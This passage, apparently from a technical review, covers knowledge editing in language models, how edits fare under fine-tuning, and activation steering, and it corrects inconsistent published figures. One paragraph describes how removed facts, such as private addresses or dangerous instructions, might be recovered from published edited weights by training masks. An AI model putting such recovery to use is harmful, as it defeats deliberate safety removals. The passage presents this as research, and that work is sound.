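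Standard fine-tuning instead goes through all the examples several times. This change alone raised edit success from 75.3% to 99.7%. Calculating each update from a batch of examples rather than a single one protected general ability. LocFT-BF uses both changes and restricts training to one well-chosen part of the model, usually a single matrix. In the largest test, it made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a far bigger model than the others in this section. The edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of paraphrases, and its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

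Those results don't measure the effect on neighbouring facts, but Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured it in *KLOD*. After 3,000 CounterFact edits with LocFT-BF, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept its earlier answer on only 1.9% of prompts outside the edits' scope, compared with 15.8% with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit scores much lower here than in the reproduction, partly because keeping the same answer is a stricter test than comparing two probabilities. LocFT-BF did better, at 51.2%, on ZsRE, which contains ordinary questions and answers rather than CounterFact's deliberately false statements. Yang and colleagues also used ZsRE for their 100,000 edits.

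The two groups also disagree about how editing affects general ability. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B (from 57.3 to 57.1), while Jeong and colleagues measured a fall from 62.1 to 41.9 with the same method. Differences in training settings may explain the gap.

Jeong and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning raising the probability of the new answer without limiting changes to the probabilities of other words. Their version stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85% and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other words. It kept 44.8% of the outside answers, and 99.7% of edits still succeeded, but fewer paraphrases worked (47.4% against 55.8%).

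The claim of 100,000 edits holds for edit success and, in Yang and colleagues' tests, for general ability, but nobody has shown that neighbouring facts remain intact at that scale. The method is also less of a hand edit, as defined at the start, because training determines the weight change, although a person still specifies each answer. Adding a new fact ideally requires training again on the whole collection.

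### Overwritten or hidden

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of where a model stores facts. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, roughly where causal tracing had located the facts. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues challenged this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, finding that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict where editing it works best.

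Yang and colleagues' results fit that finding. They tried training at 160 locations in Llama3-8B, five in each of 32 layers, and nearly all of them gave almost perfect edit success on 1,000 facts. Location mattered more for paraphrases, which worked best after edits in early layers, and for general ability, which held up better with edits to a single matrix. The matrix that ROME edits was the most reliable of the five choices, so Meng and colleagues chose well even if their explanation is incomplete.

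Causal tracing shows that information about the Space Needle passes through a certain point, and a successful edit shows that a strong enough signal there can change the answer. Neither shows that the fact is stored only there. A model adds up the contributions of its layers, so an edit can change the answer by outweighing the old fact without removing it, much as Gupta and colleagues found for the enlarged layers.

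Holmov and colleagues tested this directly. For ROME, they made 3,000 separate edits to CounterFact facts and trained a single mask for all of them, which sets selected weights in the edited matrix to zero. The training rewarded masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one, removed few weights and otherwise kept the model's behaviour close to the original. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used in its training. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask on one of the edited layers and tested it on 1,000 different edits. They ran both experiments on three models, with a new mask for each combination of method and model.

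The masks zeroed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the edited matrix. They reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the unseen ones. Zeroing weights adds no information about a fact the mask was not trained on, so when an unseen edit was reversed, the old answer must still have been available somewhere in the model.

Measurements inside the models suggest how the edit had suppressed the old answer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's edit produced a signal at the edited layer about 35 times stronger than normal, and attention in later layers then concentrated on it. The small networks in those layers still contributed to the old answer about as much as before. With the mask in place, the extra attention disappeared. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, edit success dropped from 98% to 38%, so ROME relies heavily, but not entirely, on the masked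 weights.

"Reversed" here means only that the old answer became more likely than the new one. By a stricter count, the model's top answer matched the original model's for 60% to 78% of the unseen edits. In the ROME experiments, the unseen facts also came from the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts and had only 204 different correct answers among them. The mask may therefore have benefited from answers that were common in training. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, so if a model holds a fact in several places, such an edit is unlikely to erase all of them.

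Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the edit. An airline that wants the right refund policy in its answers can accept the old policy remaining in the weights, as long as the model doesn't state it, even after fine-tuning. But if someone uses an edit to remove a private address or dangerous instructions from a model and then publishes the weights, others might recover what was removed. If the original model is public, they could make their own edits to it, train a mask to reverse those edits, and try the mask on the published version. Holmov and colleagues also see a defensive use for such masks, which could undo malicious edits.

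## Edited facts after fine-tuning

An airline that edits its chatbot's answer about refunds will probably fine-tune the chatbot again, perhaps on baggage questions. The old answer may still be in the weights, and the edit has to keep overriding it while training changes the surrounding weights. Two studies from 2025 measured how often edits survive fine-tuning. One followed 50 edited facts and compared them with facts the model had already learned. The other tested up to 10,000 edits at a time, but several of its published figures contradict one another.

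### Fifty edited facts and a hundred native ones

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, started with CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, giving the right answer a probability at least 10 percentage points higher than the next most likely answer. They edited the model to give false answers for 50 of these facts and left another 100, the native facts, unchanged as a baseline.

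They edited models with ROME, MEMIT, MALMEN and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer. MALMEN, like MEND, trains a second network to calculate the weight change. MEMIT edited ten facts at a time, while the other methods made only one edit per model. Every edit worked before the later fine-tuning began.

The edited models then went through one of four kinds of fine-tuning:

- 60,000 samples of web text
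- 3,000 true CounterFact statements that the model had previously got wrong
- 25,000 film reviews, which the model learned to classify as positive or negative
- 10,000 instructions with good answers

Wen and Zhang removed training texts that shared content words with the tested facts, so the training couldn't directly contradict an edit or reinforce a native fact. For each dataset, they stopped training at a fixed score, so all the edited models learned about the same amount from it. They counted a fact as retained if the first meaningful word of the model's answer was correct.

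After fine-tuning, the model still knew about 80% of the native facts, whatever the editing method or training data. It generally kept fewer of the edited facts. MALMEN came closest, with edits that lasted about as well as native facts except after training on CounterFact statements. Wen and Zhang repeated the instruction training on Llama3-8B, with 100,000 examples and a stricter stopping point:

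| Llama3-8B after fine-tuning | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | MALMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts retained | 37.4% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Native facts retained | 82.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |

The two rows start from different points. The edited facts fell from 100% during fine-tuning, whereas the native facts had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the researchers made the edits, and fine-tuning hardly lowered them further. Fine-tuning an unedited GPT-2 XL also left about 80%. Oddly, the model lost about a fifth of its native facts whether it was edited, fine-tuned or both. Perhaps any disturbance makes it lose the same borderline facts. The edits were still much more fragile than the native facts during fine-tuning.

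A high initial probability did not protect the edits. Before fine-tuning, the edited GPT-2 XL gave its new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretraining teaches a fact through many different phrasings and spreads it over many layers, while an edit relies on one phrasing and one layer, or a few. If so, fine-tuning can disturb everything the edit depends on.

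ROME's edits did poorly after training on web text, reviews and instructions, but lasted better than any other method's after training on CounterFact statements. Wen and Zhang hypothesize that ROME ties an edit to the short format of these statements, and that further training in the same format keeps it active. But the datasets also differed in size and stopping rule. Training on equal amounts of the same facts, written once as short statements and once as ordinary prose, would separate the effect of format from that of the amount of training.

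### What replaces a lost edit

Losing an edit doesn't usually bring the old answer back. Before editing, GPT-2 XL continued "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft" at a probability of 25.8%. ROME changed the answer to "Apple", which rose to 99.2%. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned the model on web text and recorded its most probable answers along the way:

| Passes through the training data | Most probable answer | Probability of "Apple" |
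|---|---|---|
| 0 | Apple (99.2%) | 99.2% |
| 0.4 | Apple (29.7%) | 29.7% |
| 0.8 | Intel (18.3%) | 12.6% |
| 1.2 | Intel (17.0%) | 4.9% |
| 2 | Intel (24.7%) | not in the top three |

"Microsoft" never returned to the top three. Across the 50 facts as well, the model usually switched to another answer of the same kind, such as a different company or country. Cheng and colleagues report a similar case: an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

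Holmov and colleagues recovered most old answers by zeroing some of the edited weights, so Wen and Zhang go too far in concluding that ROME erases the old fact well. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, from November 2026, recovers old answers without changing the weights. Its method, MEMENTO, learns a signal that it adds to the prompt to steer an edited model towards its earlier answers. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered 80.07% of edited facts that it had not trained on. These recovery methods train specifically to bring back old answers, while fine-tuning on unrelated text does not favour them.

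If the airline's refund edit fails, the chatbot may therefore invent a third policy instead of repeating the old one. A test that checks only for the old wording would miss this failure.

### Up to 10,000 edits at a time

Cheng and colleagues made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to a model before fine-tuning it. Their main experiments used MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, followed by full fine-tuning, LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that treats the size and direction of the weights separately. The training data came from eight sets of commonsense questions. These are the edit success rates for 1,000 edits from ZsRE, the dataset of ordinary questions and answers:

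| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.10% | 84.53% | 85.31% | 98.74% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.31% | 84.74% | 81.70% | 98.98% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 45.18% | 81.22% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 55.11% | 24.74% |
| GPT2-XL, no edits | 32.80% | 32.74% | 32.87% | 18.04% |
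| Llama2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 46.00% | 10.22% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 51.53% | 24.36% |
| Llama2, no edits | 45.61% | 46.92% | 42.30% | 22.67% |

Cheng and colleagues report that edit success on ZsRE fell by 38.10% of its starting value under full fine-tuning, 28.71% under LoRA and 29.88% under DoRA, averaged over the three models and all numbers of edits. The LoRA and DoRA columns appear to be swapped between two of the paper's tables, so the one-point difference between the two methods means little.

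The average for full fine-tuning combines losses of 4.5% on GPT-J, 35.4% on GPT2-XL and 74.4% on Llama2. On Llama2, full fine-tuning also cut the unedited model's score from 45.61% to 22.67%. It seems to have damaged the model's knowledge in general, so the loss on Llama2 is weak evidence of how fragile edits themselves are.

GPT-J kept nearly all its edits under full fine-tuning, perhaps because the training changed it less. It averaged only about 35% on the new commonsense tasks, whereas an edited GPT-J fine-tuned with DoRA averaged 67%. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-J is more robust because its edited matrices are larger, at 16,384 by 4,096 compared with 14,336 by 4,096 for Llama2. That difference seems too small to explain a loss of 4.5% on GPT-J and 74.4% on Llama2. Training each model to the same score, as Wen and Zhang did, would have made the comparison fairer.

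The LoRA results also need to be compared with the rows without edits, because ZsRE asks for true answers, some of which the model already knew. AlphaEdit's score on Llama2 fell by a little under half, from 93.23% to 50.45%, but Llama2 without any edits scored 46.92% after LoRA. If the scores cover comparable questions, the edits had raised the score by 47.6 points before fine-tuning and by only 3.5 points afterwards, so about 7% of their effect was left. MEMIT lost little on the same model because its 1,000 edits had barely raised the score.

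Edit success also depended on the training data. Cheng and colleagues compared fine-tuning on the commonsense questions with fine-tuning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Edit success was lower after HotpotQA in five of six comparisons. For GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, it was 75.56% after HotpotQA and 89.87% after the commonsense questions. Training on facts may disturb edited facts more than training on other skills does, even if the training facts differ from the edited ones.

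Some of the published figures are unusable. For 1,000 MEMIT edits on Llama2, the main table gives the same four numbers for ZsRE and CounterFact. The appendix gives separate CounterFact figures of 100% before fine-tuning, 94.0% after LoRA, 94.5% after DoRA and 47.6% after full fine-tuning. For 100 AlphaEdit edits on Llama2, the ZsRE scores after DoRA match those before fine-tuning to two decimals on all three measures, which suggests another copying error.

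The figures for Llama3.1, the newest model in the study, are less reliable. One success rate is negative, which is impossible. In 17 of the 18 AlphaEdit comparisons on edited models, DoRA scores exactly 7.57 points below LoRA, which wouldn't happen if the two had been measured separately.

### Counting the edits that survived

The edit flip ratio is the share of working edits that fine-tuning erases. It is easiest to check on CounterFact, where each edit either passes or fails. The ZsRE rates include fractions of a percent even for 100 edits, probably because an answer of several words can be partly right. Cheng and colleagues found that, of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2, 991 (99.10%) worked on CounterFact before fine-tuning and 524 (52.40%) worked after fine-tuning with LoRA.

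Only nine edits had failed at first, so at most nine of the 524 can have begun to work during fine-tuning. This means that between 515 and 524 edits survived and between 467 and 476 disappeared, which gives a flip ratio between 47% and 48%. When the same number of edits were made to the same model with MEMIT, 940 of 1,000 still worked after fine-tuning, a flip ratio of 6%.

Some of the flip ratios that Cheng and colleagues report don't match their success rates. All 1,000 of GPT-J's MEMIT edits on CounterFact worked before LoRA and 990 worked afterwards, so the flip ratio should be 1%, but their table gives 8.12%. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE, GPT-J's success rate fell from 89.81% to 23.64% after DoRA, yet the table gives a flip ratio of zero.

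The abstract's headline figure, that 25.27% of previously successful edits failed after fine-tuning, has the same problem. It is the table's flip ratio for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J under LoRA, but edit success in that test fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, a relative loss of 44%. The flip ratio should therefore be at least 44%, and higher if any failed edits began to work, unless the two measures treat partly correct answers differently. Until someone recalculates the ratios from the individual edits, the success rates are the better guide.

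### Why AlphaEdit's edits might be fragile

AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions that a sample of the model's existing knowledge doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues propose that this makes its edits easy to destroy, because other inputs don't use these directions either, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edits without affecting the loss.

The same property should also give training less reason to change them. For one training example with key *q*, plain gradient descent changes the matrix *W* by

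−*η* *g* *q*ᵀ,

where *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Applied to a direction *u* at a right angle to *q*, this change gives −*η* *g*(*q*ᵀ*u*) = 0. In the small example from the previous section, AlphaEdit protected the key (0.6, 0.8) and edited along (0.8, −0.6). Training on the protected key leaves the edited direction alone, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

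In real training, common optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient, which breaks the right angle. LoRA usually starts with random numbers in *A*, so its product *BA* can act on directions that no training example uses. Changes in earlier layers can also give the edited fact a different key. Any of these could damage an AlphaEdit edit, but the lack of a penalty is not enough to do so on its own.

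AlphaEdit's edits may not occupy special directions at all. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the projection matrix *P* on Llama3-8B is almost equal to the identity matrix, so applying it changes almost nothing. With the default settings, AlphaEdit protected only a few dozen directions. Switching off the projection while keeping the same penalty on large weight changes barely affected the scores for new facts, paraphrases and neighbours. Weakening the penalty made all three collapse. AlphaEdit's protection of other knowledge therefore seems to come mainly from keeping its changes small.

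Yang, Fu and colleagues did not fine-tune the edited models, so they did not test fragility directly. If the proposed explanation is right, a model edited with the projection should lose more edits during fine-tuning than a copy edited without it. A large difference would be surprising, though, because the projection is so close to the identity.

Cheng and colleagues' own results don't consistently show this weakness in AlphaEdit either. Under LoRA, AlphaEdit's edits were clearly more fragile than MEMIT's on Llama2 but lasted better on GPT2-XL. With 1,000 CounterFact edits on GPT2-XL, success fell from 100% to 89.3% for AlphaEdit and from 93.4% to 78.4% for MEMIT. Under full fine-tuning, GPT2-XL lost nearly all its AlphaEdit edits and kept its MEMIT edits. This would be the strongest evidence for the proposed weakness, but the CounterFact scores for 1,000 and 10,000 AlphaEdit edits are identical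 on all three measures, so they may contain another copying error.

Fine-tuning could overwhelm a small edit by making large changes throughout the model, whichever directions the edit uses. This more general explanation fits the differences between models somewhat better. Cheng and colleagues compared activations before and after editing and fine-tuning, on 40 prompts about edited facts and 40 from the fine-tuning tasks. Editing caused small changes, mostly from the edited layers onwards, while fine-tuning caused larger changes in every layer. The gap was widest in GPT2-XL and Llama2, which also lost more edits than GPT-J.

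### Edits that work only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on unrelated data sometimes makes a failed edit work. Cheng and colleagues call these emergent edits. After full fine-tuning, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT2-XL rose from 77.85% to 81.22%. One edit was supposed to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward.

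They attribute this to conflicts between edits made in the same batch. One edit raises the probability of "English", while another, meant to make the model answer "Russian" about someone else, lowers it as a side effect. Suppose the first edit adds 3 points to the score for "English" for Darrieux and the other edits together subtract 4, so the first edit fails. If fine-tuning then removes a third of the increase and three-quarters of the decrease, leaving +2 and −1, the model may now answer "English".

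The explanation holds only if fine-tuning weakens the interfering edits more than the edit itself. In another run, the same Darrieux edit worked immediately and survived fine-tuning, which gives the explanation some support. But "English" is a common word, and fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to name a common language. Repeating the batch without the edits suspected of interfering could test this. If the Darrieux edit then worked at once, interference would be the likely cause.

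Cheng and colleagues also think edits with common answers survive fine-tuning better. Their examples of surviving edits include the answers "English", "Islam" and "piano", while their examples of lost edits include "Lecanorales", an order of fungi. But they picked these examples by hand, and the lost answers also include "Poland" and "Philadelphia".

Because of emergent edits, an overseer needs to keep track of edits that failed. If the airline tried to change an answer, saw no effect and left the altered weights in place, the new answer could appear months later, after training on something else.

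### Freezing the edited layers

One way to protect edits is to leave the edited layers out of the fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang tried this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited facts in layer 1 and then trained only the layers after the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. The more layers they froze, the more edits survived. When they trained only the layers after the 40th, the model kept edited facts as reliably as native ones.

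Freezing more layers also leaves fewer to train, which could explain the improvement by itself. To control for this, Wen and Zhang ran a second experiment in which they edited layer 10 and trained a window of layers, always five layers wide, at different positions in the model. The fewest edits survived when the window was centred on layer 10. Retention of native facts hardly depended on the window's position.

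Cheng and colleagues appear to contradict this: they report in their abstract that training only the unedited layers destroys more edits than training all layers. In an earlier version of the paper, they had recommended training only the unedited layers to preserve edits. The main experiment behind both statements used AlphaEdit and DoRA on Llama2. According to its table, 98 of 100 edits worked after training all layers, but only 72 after training just the unedited layers.

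The 98.00% seems to belong to a different model. It matches the appendix's figure for GPT2-XL, as do the paraphrase and neighbour scores beside it. The appendix gives 61.00% for Llama2 under the same conditions. The same mix-up appears for 1,000 edits, where the table prints GPT2-XL's 90.55% in place of Llama2's 56.90%. With Llama2's own figures, the comparison is:

| Layers trained on Llama2 | 100 edits still working | 1,000 edits still working | Score on the new tasks (100 / 1,000 edits) |
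|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 569 | 81.7% / 81.0% |
| Only the edited layers | 66 | 578 | 65.4% / 65.4% |
| Only the other layers | 72 | 603 | 80.6% / 72.5% |

The corrected order is the reverse of the abstract's. Freezing the edited layers saved 11 of 100 edits and 34 of 1,000. This correction assumes that the last two rows come from Llama2. Their scores on neighbouring facts, between 79% and 84%, are close to Llama2's and well above GPT2-XL's, but only the original data could confirm that they do.

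The GPT-J results don't have this mix-up. After 100 MEMIT edits on ZsRE, edit success was 89.87% with all layers fine-tuned, 95.79% with only the edited layers fine-tuned, and 86.39% with only the other layers fine-tuned. Freezing the edited layers therefore gave slightly lower success than fine-tuning all layers. On CounterFact, all 100 edits survived in every condition.

Freezing protected single edits well in Wen and Zhang's tests, but gave large batches little reliable protection. One likely reason is the position of the trained layers. When the edit is in layer 1 and only layers after layer 10 are trained, the edited matrix receives the same key as before and produces the same value. Only the layers that use this value can change. Cheng and colleagues also trained layers before the edited ones, which can change the key before it reaches the edit. Freezing every layer up to and including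 the last edited one would be safer, though nobody has tested this on a large batch.

Wen and Zhang also found that with more layers frozen, they needed more passes through the data to reach the same score. They add that many edits made at different times could eventually occupy every layer, leaving none to train.

### Making edits that last

Cheng and colleagues suggest two less drastic protections but test neither. Developers could penalise changes in the edited layers' activations during fine-tuning, or remove the part of each weight update that affects the edits. For the second, let the columns of *K* be the edited keys and *U* an update that fine-tuning proposes for the edited matrix. The developers would apply

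*U*(*I* − *K*(*K*ᵀ*K*)⁻¹*K*ᵀ)

instead of *U*. Multiplying this by *K* gives zero, so the update cannot change the value of any edited key. But other layers can still change the keys themselves, and every edit uses up room for learning. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, so 10,000 independent edits would put more than half of the directions off limits in that matrix.

Research on whether edits last has mostly examined the effect of further edits rather than fine-tuning. *HiEdit* (2026) tracks the first 500 edits to Llama3-8B as the total grows to 5,000. Those 500 held up better with its method than with the methods it compares, whose scores fell sharply. This result may not carry over to fine-tuning, which shifts the whole model towards a new task, whereas each later edit aims to change one fact.

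*EtCon* (2025) edits a model in two stages. The first fine-tunes selected layers on the new fact, using reasoning that the model writes itself, and limits how far the model may drift. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for relying on the new fact in whole answers. If Wen and Zhang are right that native facts last because the model learned them in many phrasings, the second stage could make edits more durable. But the method is designed to make the model use an edit when it writes, and whether it helps edits survive later, unrelated fine-tuning is still unknown.

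Nobody appears to have repeated either retention study on a newer model. Cheng and colleagues' Llama3.1 figures are ruled out, so the most recent model with usable results is Llama3-8B. Those results cover 50 edits and one kind of fine-tuning.

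## Steering a language model while it runs

Software applies a steering vector to the activations at one layer while the model runs, and the later layers continue from the result. Unlike an edited fact, the vector isn't stored in the weights that fine-tuning changes. Suppose the airline's chatbot answers simple baggage questions in four paragraphs, and the airline wants shorter answers.

### A vector for brevity

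To make a steering vector, an engineer needs two sets of texts that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. For brevity, the engineer could pair each customer question with a one-sentence answer and with a long one. The model processes all the texts, and the engineer records the activation at a chosen layer and token, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the calculation:

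| Question | Brief answer | Long answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage allowance | (4, 2, 2) | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Choosing a seat | (2, 2, 6) | (0, 2, 3) | (2, 0, 3) |
| Mean | (3, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |

The steering vector *v* is (2, 1, 2). Its length is 3, so the unit vector in the same direction is *u* = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The dot product *h* · *u* measures how far an activation *h* points towards brevity. It is 5.33 for the average brief answer and 2.33 for the average long one.

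An engineer can use this direction in three ways while the chatbot runs:

- **Adding:** replace *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength.
- **Removing the projection:** replace *h* with *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*, which leaves nothing in the direction of brevity.
- **Scaling:** multiply the part of *h* that lies along *u* by a chosen factor and keep the rest.

The table shows the results of applying them to two activations, one that already points towards brevity and one at a right angle to that direction. The number after each vector is its dot product with *u*.

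| Operation | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4, 2), 6 | (2, −2, −1), 0 |
| Adding *v* once | (7, 5, 4), 9 | (4, −1, 1), 3 |
| Removing the projection | (1, 2, −2), 0 | (2, −2, −1), 0 |
| Doubling the part along *u* | (9, 6, 6), 12 | (2, −2, −1), 0 |

Adding the direction shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can produce brevity where the model showed none, while scaling the component only amplifies brevity already present. Removing the projection should make answers longer, but it may overshoot, since even the long answers had an average projection of 2.33. A variant called affine concept editing sets the component to a reference level instead of zero.

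The subtraction also captures any other difference between the two sets. Suppose the second coordinate reflects how readily the chatbot leaves out conditions, such as the deadline for a refund request. Each addition of *v* then raises that coordinate by 1, which makes such omissions more likely. The engineer could set the second coordinate of *v* to zero and add (2, 0, 2), which moves the activation towards brevity by 2.67 instead of 3.

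Partial orthogonalization, one of five methods compared in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026), works on this principle. It builds a second vector for a behaviour worth protecting and removes some or all of the overlap from the steering vector, but someone has to identify that behaviour first. Other methods find the direction by training a classifier to separate the two sets, or by adjusting a vector until the desired answers become likely. None of this needs much data. Goyal and Daumé used 256 training examples, and another 100 to choose the layer, token position and strength.

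### The maze and the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) gave a clear early demonstration in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

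A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16. In 11 of these grids, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check that these 11 grids affected the network's moves, the researchers replaced the values in them with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

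They then set a single activation in one grid to +5.5, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the cheese. The edit worked best for targets near the usual route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 grids raised the average probability of each step towards the target only slightly, from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13 by 13 mazes. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also have represented its location in places the researchers hadn't found.

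Mini and colleagues also made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Across 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A vector for the top-right corner attracted the network when added but had no effect when subtracted. A vector that shortens the chatbot's answers may therefore be useless for lengthening them.

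### The Golden Gate Bridge

In 2023, some of the same researchers steered language models using a method called activation addition. Contrastive activation addition followed later that year and averages over many pairs, as in the brevity example. Both methods start from a chosen behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead collected directions first, then looked for what they meant.

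Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation *x* as a sum,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

The vector *b* and the directions *d*, called features, are the same for every input. The numbers *f* show how active each feature is. Training penalises both approximation error and feature activity, so most of the *f* are zero. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

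For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change". The demonstration showed that one direction can strongly affect a model's answers, but it didn't test precision, because the bridge came up in answers to most questions.

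Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested the precision of steering with 29 features related to social bias and politics, each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. The model's exam scores held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The Hugging Face user dlouapre tried to reproduce the bridge effect in an open Llama model and also found a narrow usable range, with the best strength at about half the length of a typical activation. In the brevity example, the activation (5, 4, 2) has a length of 6.7, so adding *v*, which has a length of 3, would be about right.

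Even inside the usable range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration itself raised it by only 3.9. A label describes the texts in which a feature is active, and turning the feature up doesn't necessarily make the model produce more text of that kind.

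In one of the better results, raising a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test. But in a small preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had the intended effect about as often as feature steering did. The airline should therefore compare any brevity vector with the plain instruction "Answer in one sentence".

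### Vectors that have no effect or the opposite one

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely from one input to the next and was often the opposite of the one intended. For example, a brevity vector could cut the average answer from 200 words to 120 and still lengthen the answers to some questions.

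Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity. This is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. An engineer can check it before using a vector and treat a low value as a warning. In the brevity example, the two differences (2, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 3) have a similarity of 7 / (3 × 3.61), or 0.65. If it were near 0, the mean would describe neither question well.

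Success on one model also says little about the next. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods condense examples of a task, such as naming capitals or translating words, into a vector. The model should then do the task without seeing any examples. Function vectors add the average output of selected attention heads, and task vectors replace the activation at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the result with the same model's accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of that accuracy:

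| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, tuned for each case | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic, since they use the best layer for every combination. The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of late and early layers and doesn't use a vector. It clearly improved truthfulness scores for the first Llama model, which belongs to the family its inventors had tested, but did little for most of the other nine models. None of the three methods subtracts the means of contrasting texts, so the percentages don't measure how often a brevity vector would fail. But they show that results from one or two models can be misleading, so if the airline replaces its model, it has to test again whether steering works at all.

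Researchers can also make steering look more reliable by choosing a new strength for every test. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixed one strength per method in advance. On questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the intended answer 58% of the time without steering, 84% with contrastive activation addition, and 28% with a method based on the main direction of variation in the activations. The accuracies reported for this test are all even percentages, which suggests it had only about 50 questions, so small differences between methods mean little. When the researchers changed the role described in the prompt, contrastive activation addition's control score dropped from 0.78 to 0.67.

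### Side effects on other behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models with five methods and measured behaviours that they weren't trying to change. Their 17 datasets cover areas such as reasoning, bias, flattery, and moral and political judgement. They summarise the unintended changes in a number called entanglement:

*E* = √(mean of (score after − score before)²), taken over all the untargeted datasets

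If a brevity vector changed four other scores by +7, −7, +1 and −1 points, the average change would be zero, but *E* would be 5. Unplanned improvements also count as side effects.

Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2% in all cases. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations. The highest values were above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in the other two models. An engineer who checks a steered model only with reasoning tests is therefore testing for side effects where they are least likely. Side effects can also differ in direction between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

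Siu and colleagues divide each method's effectiveness by its entanglement. For hallucination, the ratio was above 1 in only 2 of 15 combinations of method and model. It was negative in four. Entanglement can't be negative, so steering must have made hallucination worse on average in those four.

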